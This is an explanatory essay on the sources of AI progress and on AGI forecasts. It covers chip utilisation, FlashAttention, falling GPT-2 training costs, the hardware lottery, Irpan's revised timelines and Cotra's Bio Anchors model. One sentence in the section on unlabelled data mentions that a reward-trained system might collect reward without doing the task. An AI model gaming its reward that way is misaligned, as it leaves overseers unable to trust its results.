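Hardware utilisation is the number of useful operations a chip performs per second divided by its peak rate. Only operations the model requires count as useful, so repeating work doesn't raise utilisation.

Google's 2022 language model PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on 6,144 TPU v4 chips at about 238,300 tokens per second. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 7.7 × 10^17 useful operations per second. The chips' combined peak was 1.69 × 10^18 operations per second (2.75 × 10^14 each), so the training run used about 46% of that peak. The PaLM team put the equivalent figure for GPT-3 at 21.3%. At 46%, GPT-3 would have finished training in less than half the time.

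Software accounts for only part of the difference. The two models ran on different chips, and the PaLM team had also changed the transformer so that two parts of each layer could run at the same time, which made training about 15% faster.

Chips lose time when they wait for data from memory or other chips, and when a calculation has an awkward size. PyTorch's *Accelerating Large Language Models* gives an example from nanoGPT, a small training program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. Adding 47 unused entries to the model's vocabulary made training about 25% faster, because it raised the total from 50,257 to 50,304, a multiple of 64, which suits the chip's matrix units.

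Gains from better utilisation eventually run out because utilisation can't exceed 100%. Perfect software would have trained GPT-3 at most 4.7 times faster on the same chips. In a forecast, better utilisation is therefore a one-time gain rather than a yearly growth rate. If effective compute were growing tenfold a year, doubling utilisation would bring the forecast date forward by ln 2 / ln 10 years, or less than four months.

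### FlashAttention

In a transformer, attention compares each token with the others and gives every pair a score. A softmax turns each token's scores into weights, which the model uses to average information from the other tokens. A text of 8,192 tokens has 67 million pairs, and a large model repeats the calculation many times in each layer. One table of scores takes about 134 megabytes, while each of the three inputs takes about two. The table doesn't fit into the small, fast memory on the chip, so a standard program writes it to the slower main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes the result and reads that back too.

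Many researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it with fewer operations. This often saved no time, because moving data to and from memory took longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, calculates the exact result without writing the full table of attention scores to memory. It loads the inputs in small tiles and finishes everything it can with one tile before moving on to the next.

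The difficulty is that a softmax divides by a total over all the scores, including those in tiles that the program hasn't reached. FlashAttention keeps a running total and corrects it. Take the scores 2, 1 and −1 from the next-word example, with 1 and −1 in the first tile and 2 in the second:

1. The largest score so far is 1. Subtracting it from each score, which keeps the numbers small, gives a total of e^0 + e^−2 = 1.135.
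2. The second tile has a larger score, 2. Multiplying the old total by e^(1−2) puts it on the new scale, at 0.418. Adding e^0 for the new score gives 1.418.
3. The weight for the score of 2 is 1/1.418, or 0.705, the same as when the program has all three scores at once.

The program corrects the running average in the same way. For the backward pass, it recalculates the scores instead of storing them, which takes more operations but still saves time.

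The first version of FlashAttention ran two to three times faster than standard PyTorch attention, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026). Stanford CRFM's *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports that the second version was about twice as fast as the first and brought utilisation to 72% for an entire GPT training run on Nvidia's A100 chip. Training as a whole was only about 1.3 times as fast as with the first version, because attention is only part of the work.

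On the newer H100 chip, the second version used only 35% of the peak rate. *FlashAttention-3* describes a redesign that raised this to as much as 85%, a speedup of 1.5 to 2 times. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) address another imbalance on the B200, which multiplies matrices about twice as fast as the H100 but calculates exponentials, which the softmax needs, no faster. For a tile of 128 by 128 scores, the multiplication and the exponentials now take 1,024 clock cycles each, whereas on the H100 the exponentials took half as long as the multiplication. Version 4 approximates some exponentials on other parts of the chip and skips corrections to the running total when they make little difference. It is up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's cuDNN routine and reaches up to 71% of the peak rate.

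Multiplying these speedups together would be a mistake, because they were measured on different chips and against different programs. Some of the effort also went into recovering utilisation lost in the move to each new chip. In September 2026, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) presented a program that was on average 7.3% faster than version 4 on the B200, though 1.5% slower in one of the four kinds of test.

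### Borrowing a trained model

Reusing a model that someone else has trained brings a much larger saving. Google pretrained the larger BERT on 16 of its Cloud TPU machines for four days, or 1,536 machine-hours, and released the weights. Anyone could then fine-tune a copy for one of the tasks in the BERT paper in at most an hour on a single machine. Caffe's users had shared trained image networks in the same way a few years earlier.

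OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private but from June 2020 offered access through an API, a service that lets a program send text to a model and get its output back. Using models through an API also became a way to do research. In 2022 Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems they sent to a later OpenAI model, and its accuracy on one set of problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7% without any further training.

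Irpan wrote in 2024 that the development in tools he had missed was research through APIs. An API's customers include hobbyists and software developers as well as researchers, so its owner has more reason to make it easy to use. He also agreed with the engineer Pete Warden that people had become more interested in code with a particular model built in, such as Meta's Llama or the speech recogniser Whisper, than in general libraries.

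Using a model through an API limits what a researcher can study, because the user usually can't inspect the weights and the owner can withdraw the model. In January 2024, OpenAI switched off the model that Kojima and colleagues had used, so outsiders can no longer repeat the experiment exactly.

### The cost of training GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for 168 hours. At $8 per processor per hour, that comes to about $43,000. In January 2026 Karpathy reported in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* that he had trained a model in 3.04 hours on eight H100 chips, for about $73. It slightly beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines results from 22 tests. His program, nanochat, covers all the stages of building a small chatbot.

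The time has since fallen further. nanochat's *Leaderboard* explains the records up to 9 March, and RepoPilot, a site that summarises code projects, lists one more. The costs below assume $24 an hour for the eight chips.

| Date in 2026 | Hours | Cost | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | Starting point |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic |
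| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | Twice as much text per training step |
| 4 March | 2.02 | $48 | A different dataset |
| 9 March | 1.80 | $43 | Changes found by an automated research program |
| 14 March | 1.65 | $40 | More automated research |

The March record is about 1,100 times cheaper than the 2019 run. It may have been beaten in June, when the company Recursive announced a new top result in CLS (2026), *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system*.

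Karpathy credits better hardware, software, methods and data. Published figures allow a rough split of the saving up to January, when the cost had fallen nearly 600-fold. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and, by Karpathy's estimate, trained on 100 billion tokens including repeats, which makes 9 × 10^20 operations. The January log records 4.3 × 10^19. Prices and peak speeds then give the number of operations a dollar could buy, and the rest is utilisation:

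| What changed | 2019 | January 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed (method and data) | 9 × 10^20 | 4.3 × 10^19 | 21 times |
| Peak operations per dollar (hardware) | 1.9 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 6.3 times |
| Utilisation (mainly software) | 11% | 49% | 4.5 times |

The gains multiply together to give the total. Irpan had argued in 2020 that improvements in different parts of the research process generally combine this way. But the split between the gains from method and data and those from utilisation depends on how many times OpenAI repeated its training text, which could be three times more or less than Karpathy's estimate. With a third as many repeats as he estimated, method and data would account for a factor of 7 and utilisation for 13. With three times as many, the factors would be about 62 and 1.5. The hardware figure doesn't depend on his estimate.

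In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach made a similar calculation for a 2024 run by Karpathy that cost $672. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 to hardware prices, 3 to needing fewer operations and 2.25 to utilisation and similar gains. The hardware factor looks too high because it is based on a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, which applies only when half of a model's weights are zero. Zadouri and colleagues give about 1,000 trillion for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Using their figure lowers the hardware factor to about 5.5 and raises the one for utilisation and similar gains to about 4.5.

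The effects of method and data are harder to separate, though some of the records help. The new dataset on 4 March cut training time by 27%, which *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) calls a larger gain than most changes of architecture bring at this scale. Karpathy had tried three other datasets without success. Part of the gain may be specific to the test, because, as Gundlach points out about an earlier dataset, text that resembles the test questions raises the score without necessarily making the model better in general.

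The NanoGPT speedrun is a related contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss as fast as possible, with the data and chips held fixed. The evaluation group METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Gundlach estimates that almost all of the speedup came from needing fewer operations, and only a factor of 1.1 from running them faster. The starting program already used FlashAttention and other well-optimised code, which left little room to improve utilisation.

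The speedrun also gives some evidence on how much researchers gain from reusing each other's work. By METR's classification, ideas taken directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3 times and newly invented ones 1.6 times. One contestant gained 30% mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a new PyTorch feature. However, the list leaves out failed attempts, and tricks that work on a model this small may fail on a large one.

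These prices exclude the work of finding the improvements. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated that the human labour behind each further 1% of improvement in the speedrun cost very roughly $2,500, more than 30 times the price of Karpathy's January run. Scores also vary between runs. When Karpathy trained the 4 March model seven times with the same settings, three runs scored below GPT-2, although the average was just above it.

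### The hardware lottery

Tools speed up some ideas much more than others, and ideas that run slowly get fewer experiments and may look worse than they are. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google argued that this was holding research back. Their main example was the capsule network, a design by Hinton and colleagues in which units pass each other small matrices instead of single numbers. Libraries had very fast routines for the standard operations of image networks but none for the operations capsules needed. Researchers could build capsule networks from the existing routines, but the networks ran slowly and used a lot of memory, and writing a fast routine took expertise that few researchers had.

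Sara Hooker, also at Google, named the problem in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is neural networks. The main ideas behind them were in place by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time ran them poorly. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats from unlabelled video frames. Hooker notes that a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

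Chip design has since reinforced the pattern. The B200 doubled the speed of matrix multiplication, the operation that current networks use most, but left several other units unchanged. Zadouri and colleagues describe this as a general trend among chipmakers. As a result, ideas that need other operations fall further behind with each generation of chips.

Irpan's 2024 account is more favourable to this concentration on one architecture. As researchers adopted the transformer by default, tools became more specialised, and he doubts that FlashAttention would have mattered so much if nearly every modern project didn't use attention. Months of work on one routine are worthwhile when thousands of teams will run it. Some newer tools also make it easier to depart from the standard design. FlexAttention lets researchers write new forms of attention without GPU programming, and the language used for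 FlashAttention-4 compiles 20 to 30 times faster than the older approach, so researchers can test variants sooner.

But these are still variants of attention. Irpan's point explains why tools for the transformer improved so quickly, but it doesn't answer Barham and Isard's complaint about everything else. A forecast can count the gains in tools in full if transformers are enough for general AI. If general AI needs a different architecture, that architecture will at first have to compete without most of those gains, and a forecast that assumes them will be too early.

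## August 2020: the argument that labels and tools had been misjudged

In an August 2020 post, Irpan compared two of his forecasts. He made the earlier one in 2015, when he was new to machine learning and most successful systems learned from labeled data.

| Probability that AGI has arrived | 2015 forecast | 2020 forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 | 10 years earlier |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 | 5 years earlier |
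| 90% | 2070 | 2070 | None |

Irpan admitted that both the years and the size of the shift came from "a gut feeling", and invited readers to look at his reasons and choose their own adjustment. He thought he had been too certain, had overlooked improvements in tools, and had underestimated both how fast unsupervised learning would progress and how much computing power mattered.

Irpan's greater uncertainty explains some of the shift by itself. His 2015 forecast put a 40% chance on the five years from 2045 to 2050 and another 40% on the following twenty, a split he came to see as "absurdly skewed". Research had also surprised him more often than he thought normal. Unsupervised learning had improved much faster than he expected and reinforcement learning a little faster, but transfer learning, in which a model uses what it learned on one task to do another, had improved more slowly. He therefore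 widened the gap between his 10% and 90% years from 25 years to 35.

A wider forecast can have an earlier 10% year even without evidence of faster progress. Widening the 2015 forecast to span 35 years around its median gives 2043 (10%), 2050 (50%) and 2078 (90%), which leaves a shift of five to eight years for the other reasons to explain. Widening it with the 90% year held at 2070 gives 2035, 2042 and 2070, which accounts for the whole shift. The dates alone can't show how much weight he gave to labels and tools, so those arguments have to be judged on their merits.

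### How many labels a larger model needs

Irpan had expected labels to hold progress back. Defining a model ten times as large is easy, and training it doesn't take ten times as many people, but producing ten times as many labels does. Labelling software and crowd-work sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk had made labelling faster, but it still needed people because, in Irpan's view, labels are ultimately about human preferences.

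How serious the problem is depends on how many more labels a larger model needs. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured a related quantity for images. They trained networks of 89,000 to 121 million parameters on portions of ImageNet, from one labelled photograph per class up to 800, and looked for the network size that did best on each portion. The best size s grew with the number of photographs m as

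s ∝ m^0.573

Irpan solved this for m to get m ∝ s^(1/0.573), or s^1.745. A network ten times as large would need 10^1.745, or about 56 times, as many labelled photographs. For networks that predict words, Hestness and colleagues found exponents of 0.69 to 0.78, so a network ten times as large would need 19 to 28 times as much data.

The overfitting rule from Kaplan and colleagues gives only 5.5 times. Irpan put the answer between 4 and 50 times and used 4 as a generous assumption. Two years later, the rule from Hoffmann and colleagues gave 10.

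ImageNet's 1.2 million training labels show what these multiples would mean in working time. Suppose a person takes ten seconds per label and works 2,000 hours a year. One person could then label the whole set in about 20 months. For a model 100 times as large, roughly the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, the rules give very different amounts of work:

| Rule | Data for a model 10 times larger | Data for a model 100 times larger | Years of work for one person |
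|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness, images | 56 times | 3,100 times | 5,200 |
| Hestness, words | 19 to 28 times | 370 to 790 times | 610 to 1,300 |
| Hoffmann | 10 times | 100 times | 170 |
| Kaplan, to limit overfitting | 5.5 times | 30 times | 50 |

Only the top row comes from experiments with human labels. The bottom row's 50 years of labelling would hardly be a limit, since a large company could pay for it. That figure is for simple labels, though, and naming the object in a photograph is about the easiest kind. If each label took an hour, as checking a computer program might, even the bottom row would require 18,000 years of work.

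The figure of 56 is probably too high for Irpan's purpose. Hestness and colleagues asked which network suits a given amount of data, and a network larger than the best size may still be better than a small one trained on less data. Irpan mistook the overfitting rule for a fixed-budget one, so he also misjudged why the two teams disagreed. The more likely reason is that Hestness's team asked about the best network for the data, while the other team asked about overfitting.

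The same experiments contain better support for Irpan's worry, and it doesn't depend on model size. Hestness and colleagues found that the share of misclassified photographs fell as m^−0.309, where m is the number of labelled photographs, so halving it took 2^(1/0.309), or 9.4 times, as many labels. Halving the error of a speech recogniser took about 10 times as much transcribed speech. For translation, the trend implied about 225 times as many translated sentences. Better network designs lowered the error at every amount of data but did not make it fall faster as data grew. A good new design could therefore save a fixed proportion of the labels, but the next halving of the error would still require the same multiple of labels.

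### What unlabelled data changes

With unlabelled data, the size of a dataset no longer depends on how many hours people spend on it. OpenAI filtered the web pages for GPT-3, but nobody had to check every sentence. Irpan accepts that labelled examples are more useful than the same number of unlabelled ones, but thinks the fair comparison is between the amounts of each that the same effort can produce. Even if one labelled example teaches a model as much as a hundred unlabelled ones, unlabelled data is still better when an hour's work produces a thousand times as many examples.

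Irpan compared this with the earlier enthusiasm for "Big Data". Executives had been excited by charts of how fast the world was producing data, and researchers had laughed at them because most of that data was useless for machine learning. Irpan wrote that the researchers would turn out to have been wrong to laugh if unsupervised learning could get even a little value out of junk data.

Larger models still need more data, and processing that data takes compute. A model ten times as large that trains on ten times as much text takes 100 times the compute, by the formula C = 6ND. Using unlabelled data thus meant that training was limited by computing power instead of human labour, and computing power was easier to buy.

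People still have to show a model which task to do, write the tests that measure whether it succeeds, and check that a system trained by reward is not getting the reward without doing the task. A small amount of this work can make a large difference. Irpan (2024) later pointed out that a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions paired with good responses, had outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters that had not been tuned this way.

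### Judging the future by today's tools

Irpan took his argument about tools from a 2017 essay he had put off reading for years, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. Smoke under a door is stronger evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but an alarm lets people leave the building without looking foolish. Yudkowsky expected no such signal before AGI. Friends had told Irpan this much, and he thought he already knew the argument. A section on why experts believe AGI is far away changed his mind.

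One common reason was that current systems take enormous effort to get working. Yudkowsky asked in response: if one computer science graduate can now do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks N years ago, how large is N? The most common reply was five. In 2012 a good image classifier was a major research result, but by 2017 a student had TensorFlow, faster chips and several standard tricks that made networks easy to train.

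Researchers at the frontier don't feel this improvement, because they are paid to solve hard problems and move on as soon as the old ones become easy. Their work will therefore feel difficult until AGI arrives, so that feeling is of little use in predicting the date. Irpan draws the same conclusion about tools, which always seem inadequate to the people using them because nobody has had time to build the perfect tool for a problem that is three months old.

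The five-year figure is only an impression from people on Twitter whose credentials Yudkowsky didn't know. Karpathy's three-hour training run for a model as good as GPT-2, seven years after the original, fits the pattern. But redoing something is easier than doing it first, even with the same tools, because the student knows that it is possible and roughly how to do it. Nobody knows that about AGI, so the comparison overstates how much AGI research would gain from better tools.

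The historical examples have a similar weakness, because they are well known precisely because the experts were wrong. Yudkowsky cites Wilbur Wright, who thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and Enrico Fermi, who was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Irpan adds Rémi Coulom, who builds Go-playing programs and, two years before AlphaGo, put superhuman play about ten years away. Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. The examples are a good reason to widen a forecast but a weaker reason to move it earlier. The argument for an earlier date is that estimates based on today's tools err on the late side.

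Irpan's example of a tool comes from computer vision. Researchers once represented images with SIFT features, a hand-designed way of summarising small patches of a picture. Neural networks that learned their own features replaced SIFT, and vision specialists moved on to designing better networks. Each advance also gave Irpan, who worked on robots, a better tool.

He also saw GPT-3 as an early sign of better tools. In July 2020 a developer had used it to turn plain descriptions of a web page into code. Irpan expected that if such tools became five times better, they could greatly speed up routine programming. They might also help with automated searches for better models, which can only try options that somebody has already coded. He thought OpenAI's project to solve a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand had mostly been a year of people working out which features of the simulation to vary. If a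 program could quickly write the code for each new variation, such methods would look more promising.

### Whether the gains multiply

Irpan thought tools had a large effect because improvements in different parts of research mostly multiply. Ten improvements of 26% each combine into a roughly tenfold improvement (1.26^10 ≈ 10). Ten specialists could each plausibly find a 26% improvement, while finding a single tenfold improvement might take a paradigm shift.

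The calculation is right when every improvement applies to the whole of the same quantity, as the gains in method, hardware and utilisation did to the cost of training GPT-2.

Multiplying the speedups together is wrong for tools that save time on different parts of a project. Suppose a project has ten stages of ten hours each, and ten new tools each make a different stage 1.26 times as fast. Every stage now takes 7.9 hours and the project takes 79, so the project is 1.26 times as fast, not 10 times as fast as multiplying would suggest. Even a tool that made one stage ten times as fast would only reduce the total to 91 hours. Among Irpan's examples, better use of processors multiplies with other savings in training, but faster debugging only reduces the time spent debugging.

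Improvements to the same training run can also overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute each of several well-known changes saved in small language models. The changes included different optimisers, ways of encoding word order and the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving over the LSTM, but combining the changes in one model gave a 7.9-fold saving.

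On a logarithmic scale, 7.9 is about two-thirds of 21.7, so a third of the gain was lost. If Irpan's ten improvements overlapped as much, they would give a 4.7-fold gain instead of a tenfold one, and a tenfold gain would take about fifteen improvements. This is only a rough guide, because the models had at most 29 million parameters and the tests did not cover software or working methods.

The NanoGPT speedrun supports Irpan's other claim, that many small improvements can match a large one. Each of the 77 records that METR counted made training 4.6% faster on average, and together they made it 31 times faster. METR rated most of the progress as fairly unoriginal. Shallow or moderate changes, such as adopting a new library or adjusting a setting, made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas made it another 1.5 times faster.

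These gains multiply by construction because each record is measured against the previous one, so any overlap with earlier gains has already reduced the measured gain. METR also leaves open how faster pretraining would combine with the rest of AI research.

### Whether trends already include better tools

If tools have improved steadily for years, a forecast that extends measured progress already includes their effect. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that, at the scale of GPT-2, training efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026. Better libraries and shared code helped researchers achieve that rate, so anyone who projects it forward assumes that tools will keep improving at a similar pace.

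An invented example shows what happens if a forecaster leaves tools out or counts them twice. Suppose AGI needs a million times today's effective compute, and that training compute grows 4.1 times a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. Suppose also that efficiency would grow only 1.3 times a year if tools stopped improving:

| Assumption | Yearly growth in efficiency | Wait for AGI |
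|---|---|---|
| Tools stay as they are | 1.3 times | 8.3 years |
| The measured trend continues | 1.6 times | 7.3 years |
| The measured trend, plus a separate allowance for tools | 1.97 times | 6.6 years |

A forecast that ignores tools is a year too late, and one that adds them to a trend that already includes them is about nine months too early. A trend forecast should change only if tools start to improve faster or slower than before.

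Yudkowsky thought most experts who called AGI distant were not using a model of progress. At a conference, he asked a panel of them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any, and another named a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that require the reader to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50% to 60%, and within months one scored about 70%. The Winograd prediction had not failed when Yudkowsky wrote, but he thought the panel's hesitation showed that they had little basis for their confidence about the next few decades.

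Irpan's 2015 forecast seems to have been of this kind. He gives no calculation for it and says that he had not properly accounted for tools, so it made sense to take a few years off the forecast. He could make this correction only once, and when he looked back in 2024, he found tools "progressing as expected", which gave him no reason to move the date again.

Extending a trend is risky because the conditions behind it may change. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that much of the measured gain in efficiency came from growing compute rather than a steady supply of new ideas. If they are right, efficiency would improve more slowly if compute grew more slowly, however good the tools became.

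### Compute, and a product to pay for it

In 2015 Irpan guessed that half of the progress towards AGI would come from compute and half from better algorithms. By 2020 he had changed his guess to 65% compute and 35% algorithms. He calls this split a "horrid simplification", because new ideas make better use of hardware and more hardware lets researchers test more ideas.

One way to measure the split is to count factors of ten. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that, over roughly a decade, the compute used for language models grew by seven factors of ten and the models' efficiency by a little over four factors of ten. Compute's share would then be about 62%, close to Irpan's guess, but the group's own experiments suggest that efficiency improved much less for small models.

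He expected compute to grow more reliably than ideas, so giving compute a larger role brought his forecast closer. The supply of ideas depends on the number of machine learning researchers, whereas people all over the world pay for better hardware whenever they buy a phone or a computer. He did not estimate how much compute AGI would need, and he disliked the usual method, which is to guess the computing power of the human brain and predict when hardware will match it.

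Irpan also saw room for models to grow. GPT-3 was about a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and he knew of no good reason to be confident that another hundredfold increase would bring nothing new. Kaplan and colleagues expected their scaling laws to break down at less than six times the size of GPT-3, but Irpan thought models would then keep improving at a different rate. OpenAI had also trained transformers to produce music and images. They were not the best systems for either, but they worked well enough to suggest that one model could learn from text, sound and video together, which would greatly increase the supply of unlabelled data.

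To test his scepticism, Irpan assumed that AGI would arrive soon and asked how that could happen. There would be little time for new ideas, so AGI would have to come from scaling up existing methods, which someone would have to fund. In his scenario, a company builds a product on a model at least as large as GPT-3, and businesses buy it because it makes people much more productive. The revenue pays for more hardware, including spare capacity for busy periods, which the company's researchers use at other times to train larger models. As the models improve, more researchers work on the same few methods and learn from each other, and hardly anyone trains a model from scratch.

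Part of this had already happened. Google had realised in 2013 that its growing use of neural networks could force it to double its number of data centres, and designed its own chip, the TPU, in response. But the full scenario also required that models learn successfully from several kinds of data, that new abilities keep appearing as models grew, and that hardware and clean energy keep up. Irpan thought it unlikely that all of this would go right, but possible enough to take seriously.

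### His doubts and his readers' replies

Irpan mainly worried that language might be a special case. Text can express almost any task, and he mentions a professor's view that a machine able to understand and answer every question might as well be a person. Language is also made of parts that recombine in regular ways, which may make it unusually easy to learn without labels. Word vectors had worked years before anything comparable did for images, and even SimCLR and its successors had nothing like GPT-3's range. If language was the exception, Irpan wrote, he might be paying too much attention to the successes. The slow progress of transfer learning also made him cautious, and because of these doubts he moved his estimates by only a few years.

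Some readers on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI forecasts, thought he should have moved his forecast further. One found it odd that he gave general AI a 10% chance of arriving in the next 15 years and a 40% chance in the following ten, since this implied surprising confidence about the near future. Another plotted the forecast as a curve, which made the jump much more obvious, and a third suspected that many people would change their timelines if they saw them drawn.

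Another objection was that the definition of AGI left unclear whether "95% of economically valuable work" meant the jobs of 2020 or whatever people would be doing when AGI arrived. Two hundred years ago most work was farming, and machines have since taken over more than 95% of it, yet people still have jobs. Irpan later explained that AI doing 95% of everyone's work would count, and so would AI doing all the work of 95% of people, but this did not settle which year's work to count.

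In the most substantial reply, a reader asked why the chance of AGI by 2035 was only 10% if compute was responsible for 65% of progress. The reader expected compute per dollar to grow 20 to 100 times by then, and training budgets 1,000 times, which would multiply the compute used in the largest training runs by 20,000 to 100,000. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, so those runs would take between 6 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^28.

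The two numbers are compatible, because compute's share of progress is not the probability that compute will be enough. If AGI also needs new ideas, those ideas could determine the date even if they make up only 35% of the progress. If scaling existing methods would work, and the compute needed is equally likely to be any power of ten up to 10^12 times GPT-3's, then growth of 20,000 to 100,000 times would have a 36% to 42% chance of being enough. An overall probability of 10% would therefore imply about a one-in-four chance that scaling works at all, which is consistent with Irpan's view that his own scaling scenario was unlikely. But the result depends heavily on the assumed range. If AGI needed at most 10^6 times GPT-3's compute, the same one-in-four chance would give about 20% by 2035.

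## 2020 to 2024: forecasts built on computing power, and how they were revised

Irpan gave compute most of the credit in 2020 but never estimated how much of it AGI would need. Other forecasters started from such an estimate. They treated better learning methods and tools mainly as a yearly reduction in the compute required, and the best-known forecast seems to have set the rate of that reduction much too low.

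### The case for compute

The reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use computation have won in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper. During a project of a few years, a researcher's compute is roughly fixed, so the quickest way to get better results is to build in human knowledge of the problem. A little later, far more compute is available, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes the one built on human knowledge. Sutton's examples include chess, where massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 while many researchers were still trying to encode how people understand the game, and computer vision, where learned features replaced hand-designed ones such as SIFT. He thought search and learning were the two kinds of method that could keep using more compute.

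Learning from unlabelled data fits this pattern better than supervised learning, which still needs people to label the data. But Sutton's essay is about which methods work best, and it doesn't give an amount of compute or a date for general AI.

In May 2020, shortly after the GPT-3 paper, the essayist Gwern Branwen turned the pattern into a prediction called the scaling hypothesis. In its strong form, once researchers have an architecture that scales, such as the transformer, they can just train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. In the weak form, compute helps researchers search for the right algorithms, but they still have to invent each part of an intelligent system.

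Gwern expected next-word prediction to produce reasoning because a model learns the easy things first. Once it has mastered spelling, grammar and common facts, it can lower its loss further only by predicting harder words correctly, some of which depend on following an argument or tracking what a character knows. These words are rare, so large gains in reasoning may lower the loss only slightly. This mechanism is plausible, but it can't be used to calculate how low the loss must go before a model can do most jobs.

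### How Bio Anchors reaches a date

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy tried to fill that gap with a draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, which she posted in September 2020. It forecasts transformative AI, roughly as Karnofsky had defined it for the same organisation, rather than AGI. Cotra treats compute as the main bottleneck, as Epoch AI explains in a visual guide, and estimates when somebody will be able to afford enough of it. Her method, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) sets out in steps, begins with the human brain.

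Cotra assumed that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, though the estimate she used ranged from 10^13 to 10^17. She assumed that an artificial model would need more, about 10^16 operations per "subjective second". This is a second of the model's own experience, which for a language model is roughly the text a person reads in a second.

The next step is the compute needed to train such a model, which is roughly

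training compute = F × H × D

where F is the number of operations per subjective second, D is the number of data points, and H is the horizon, the amount of experience the model needs before it can tell whether it did well. Predicting a word has a horizon of about a second. Managing a project might have one of months. Cotra estimated D from the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, and her median was about 22 trillion data points. With F at 10^16, the horizon makes an enormous difference:

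| Horizon | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds | 7 × 10^30 | 23 million |
| One day | 2 × 10^34 | 60 billion |
| One year | 7 × 10^36 | 20 trillion |

These single values are for illustration; Cotra used wide distributions. She gave 20% of the weight to short horizons (seconds to minutes), 30% to medium ones (up to about a week and a half) and 15% to long ones. Three other anchors shared 25%. The first was the computation a human brain does while growing up, about 10^24 operations. The second took the number of parameters from the size of the human genome. The third was all the computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history, about 10^41 operations, more than 90% of it by nematode worms. The last 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was too low.

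This calculation doesn't mention labels, but it depends on the model being able to learn without them. At ten seconds each, 22 trillion labels would take one person working full time about 30 million years to produce. By 2020, Cotra could take it for granted that a model would learn from unlabelled data.

Three trends then determine what a developer can afford:

1. **Price.** A dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020, and Cotra expected that number to double every two and a half years.
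2. **Spending.** The largest training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and the sum would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country.
3. **Algorithmic progress.** Better methods would cut the compute required by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

On these assumptions, a dollar buys about 4 × 10^20 operations by 2050. Spending reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s and is about $500 billion in 2050, enough for 2 × 10^32 operations. Thirty years of algorithmic progress, at a factor of 1.3 per year, multiply that by 2,600, which gives an effective compute of about 5 × 10^35. That is enough for the one-day horizon in the table but not the one-year horizon.

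From the full distributions, Cotra estimated a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Her median was about 2090 with conservative assumptions and about 2040 with aggressive ones.

### Cotra's revision of 2022

Two years later, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, which raised the odds from 0.18 to 0.54. She calculated that her new evidence and arguments must therefore have been about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. She also brought her median forecast forward to about 2040.

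Her main reason was that she had lowered the bar for how capable the model had to be. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost anything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most of the work of machine learning researchers and engineers might be enough, because AI systems that speed up AI research would soon produce the more general system. Her example is a field that needs ten more years to build an AI scientist, but would need only one year if it suddenly had AI developers that made it ten times as fast.

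The lower bar also shortened the horizon. Cotra had expected that the first transformative models would have to be trained to learn new skills efficiently, and each exercise in that training takes a long time. A model that writes code and runs machine learning experiments may not need this ability. Code is plentiful, much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself, and a researcher can often test a small change quickly. In the table above, moving from a one-day horizon to a 32-second one cuts the training computation by a factor of 2,700.

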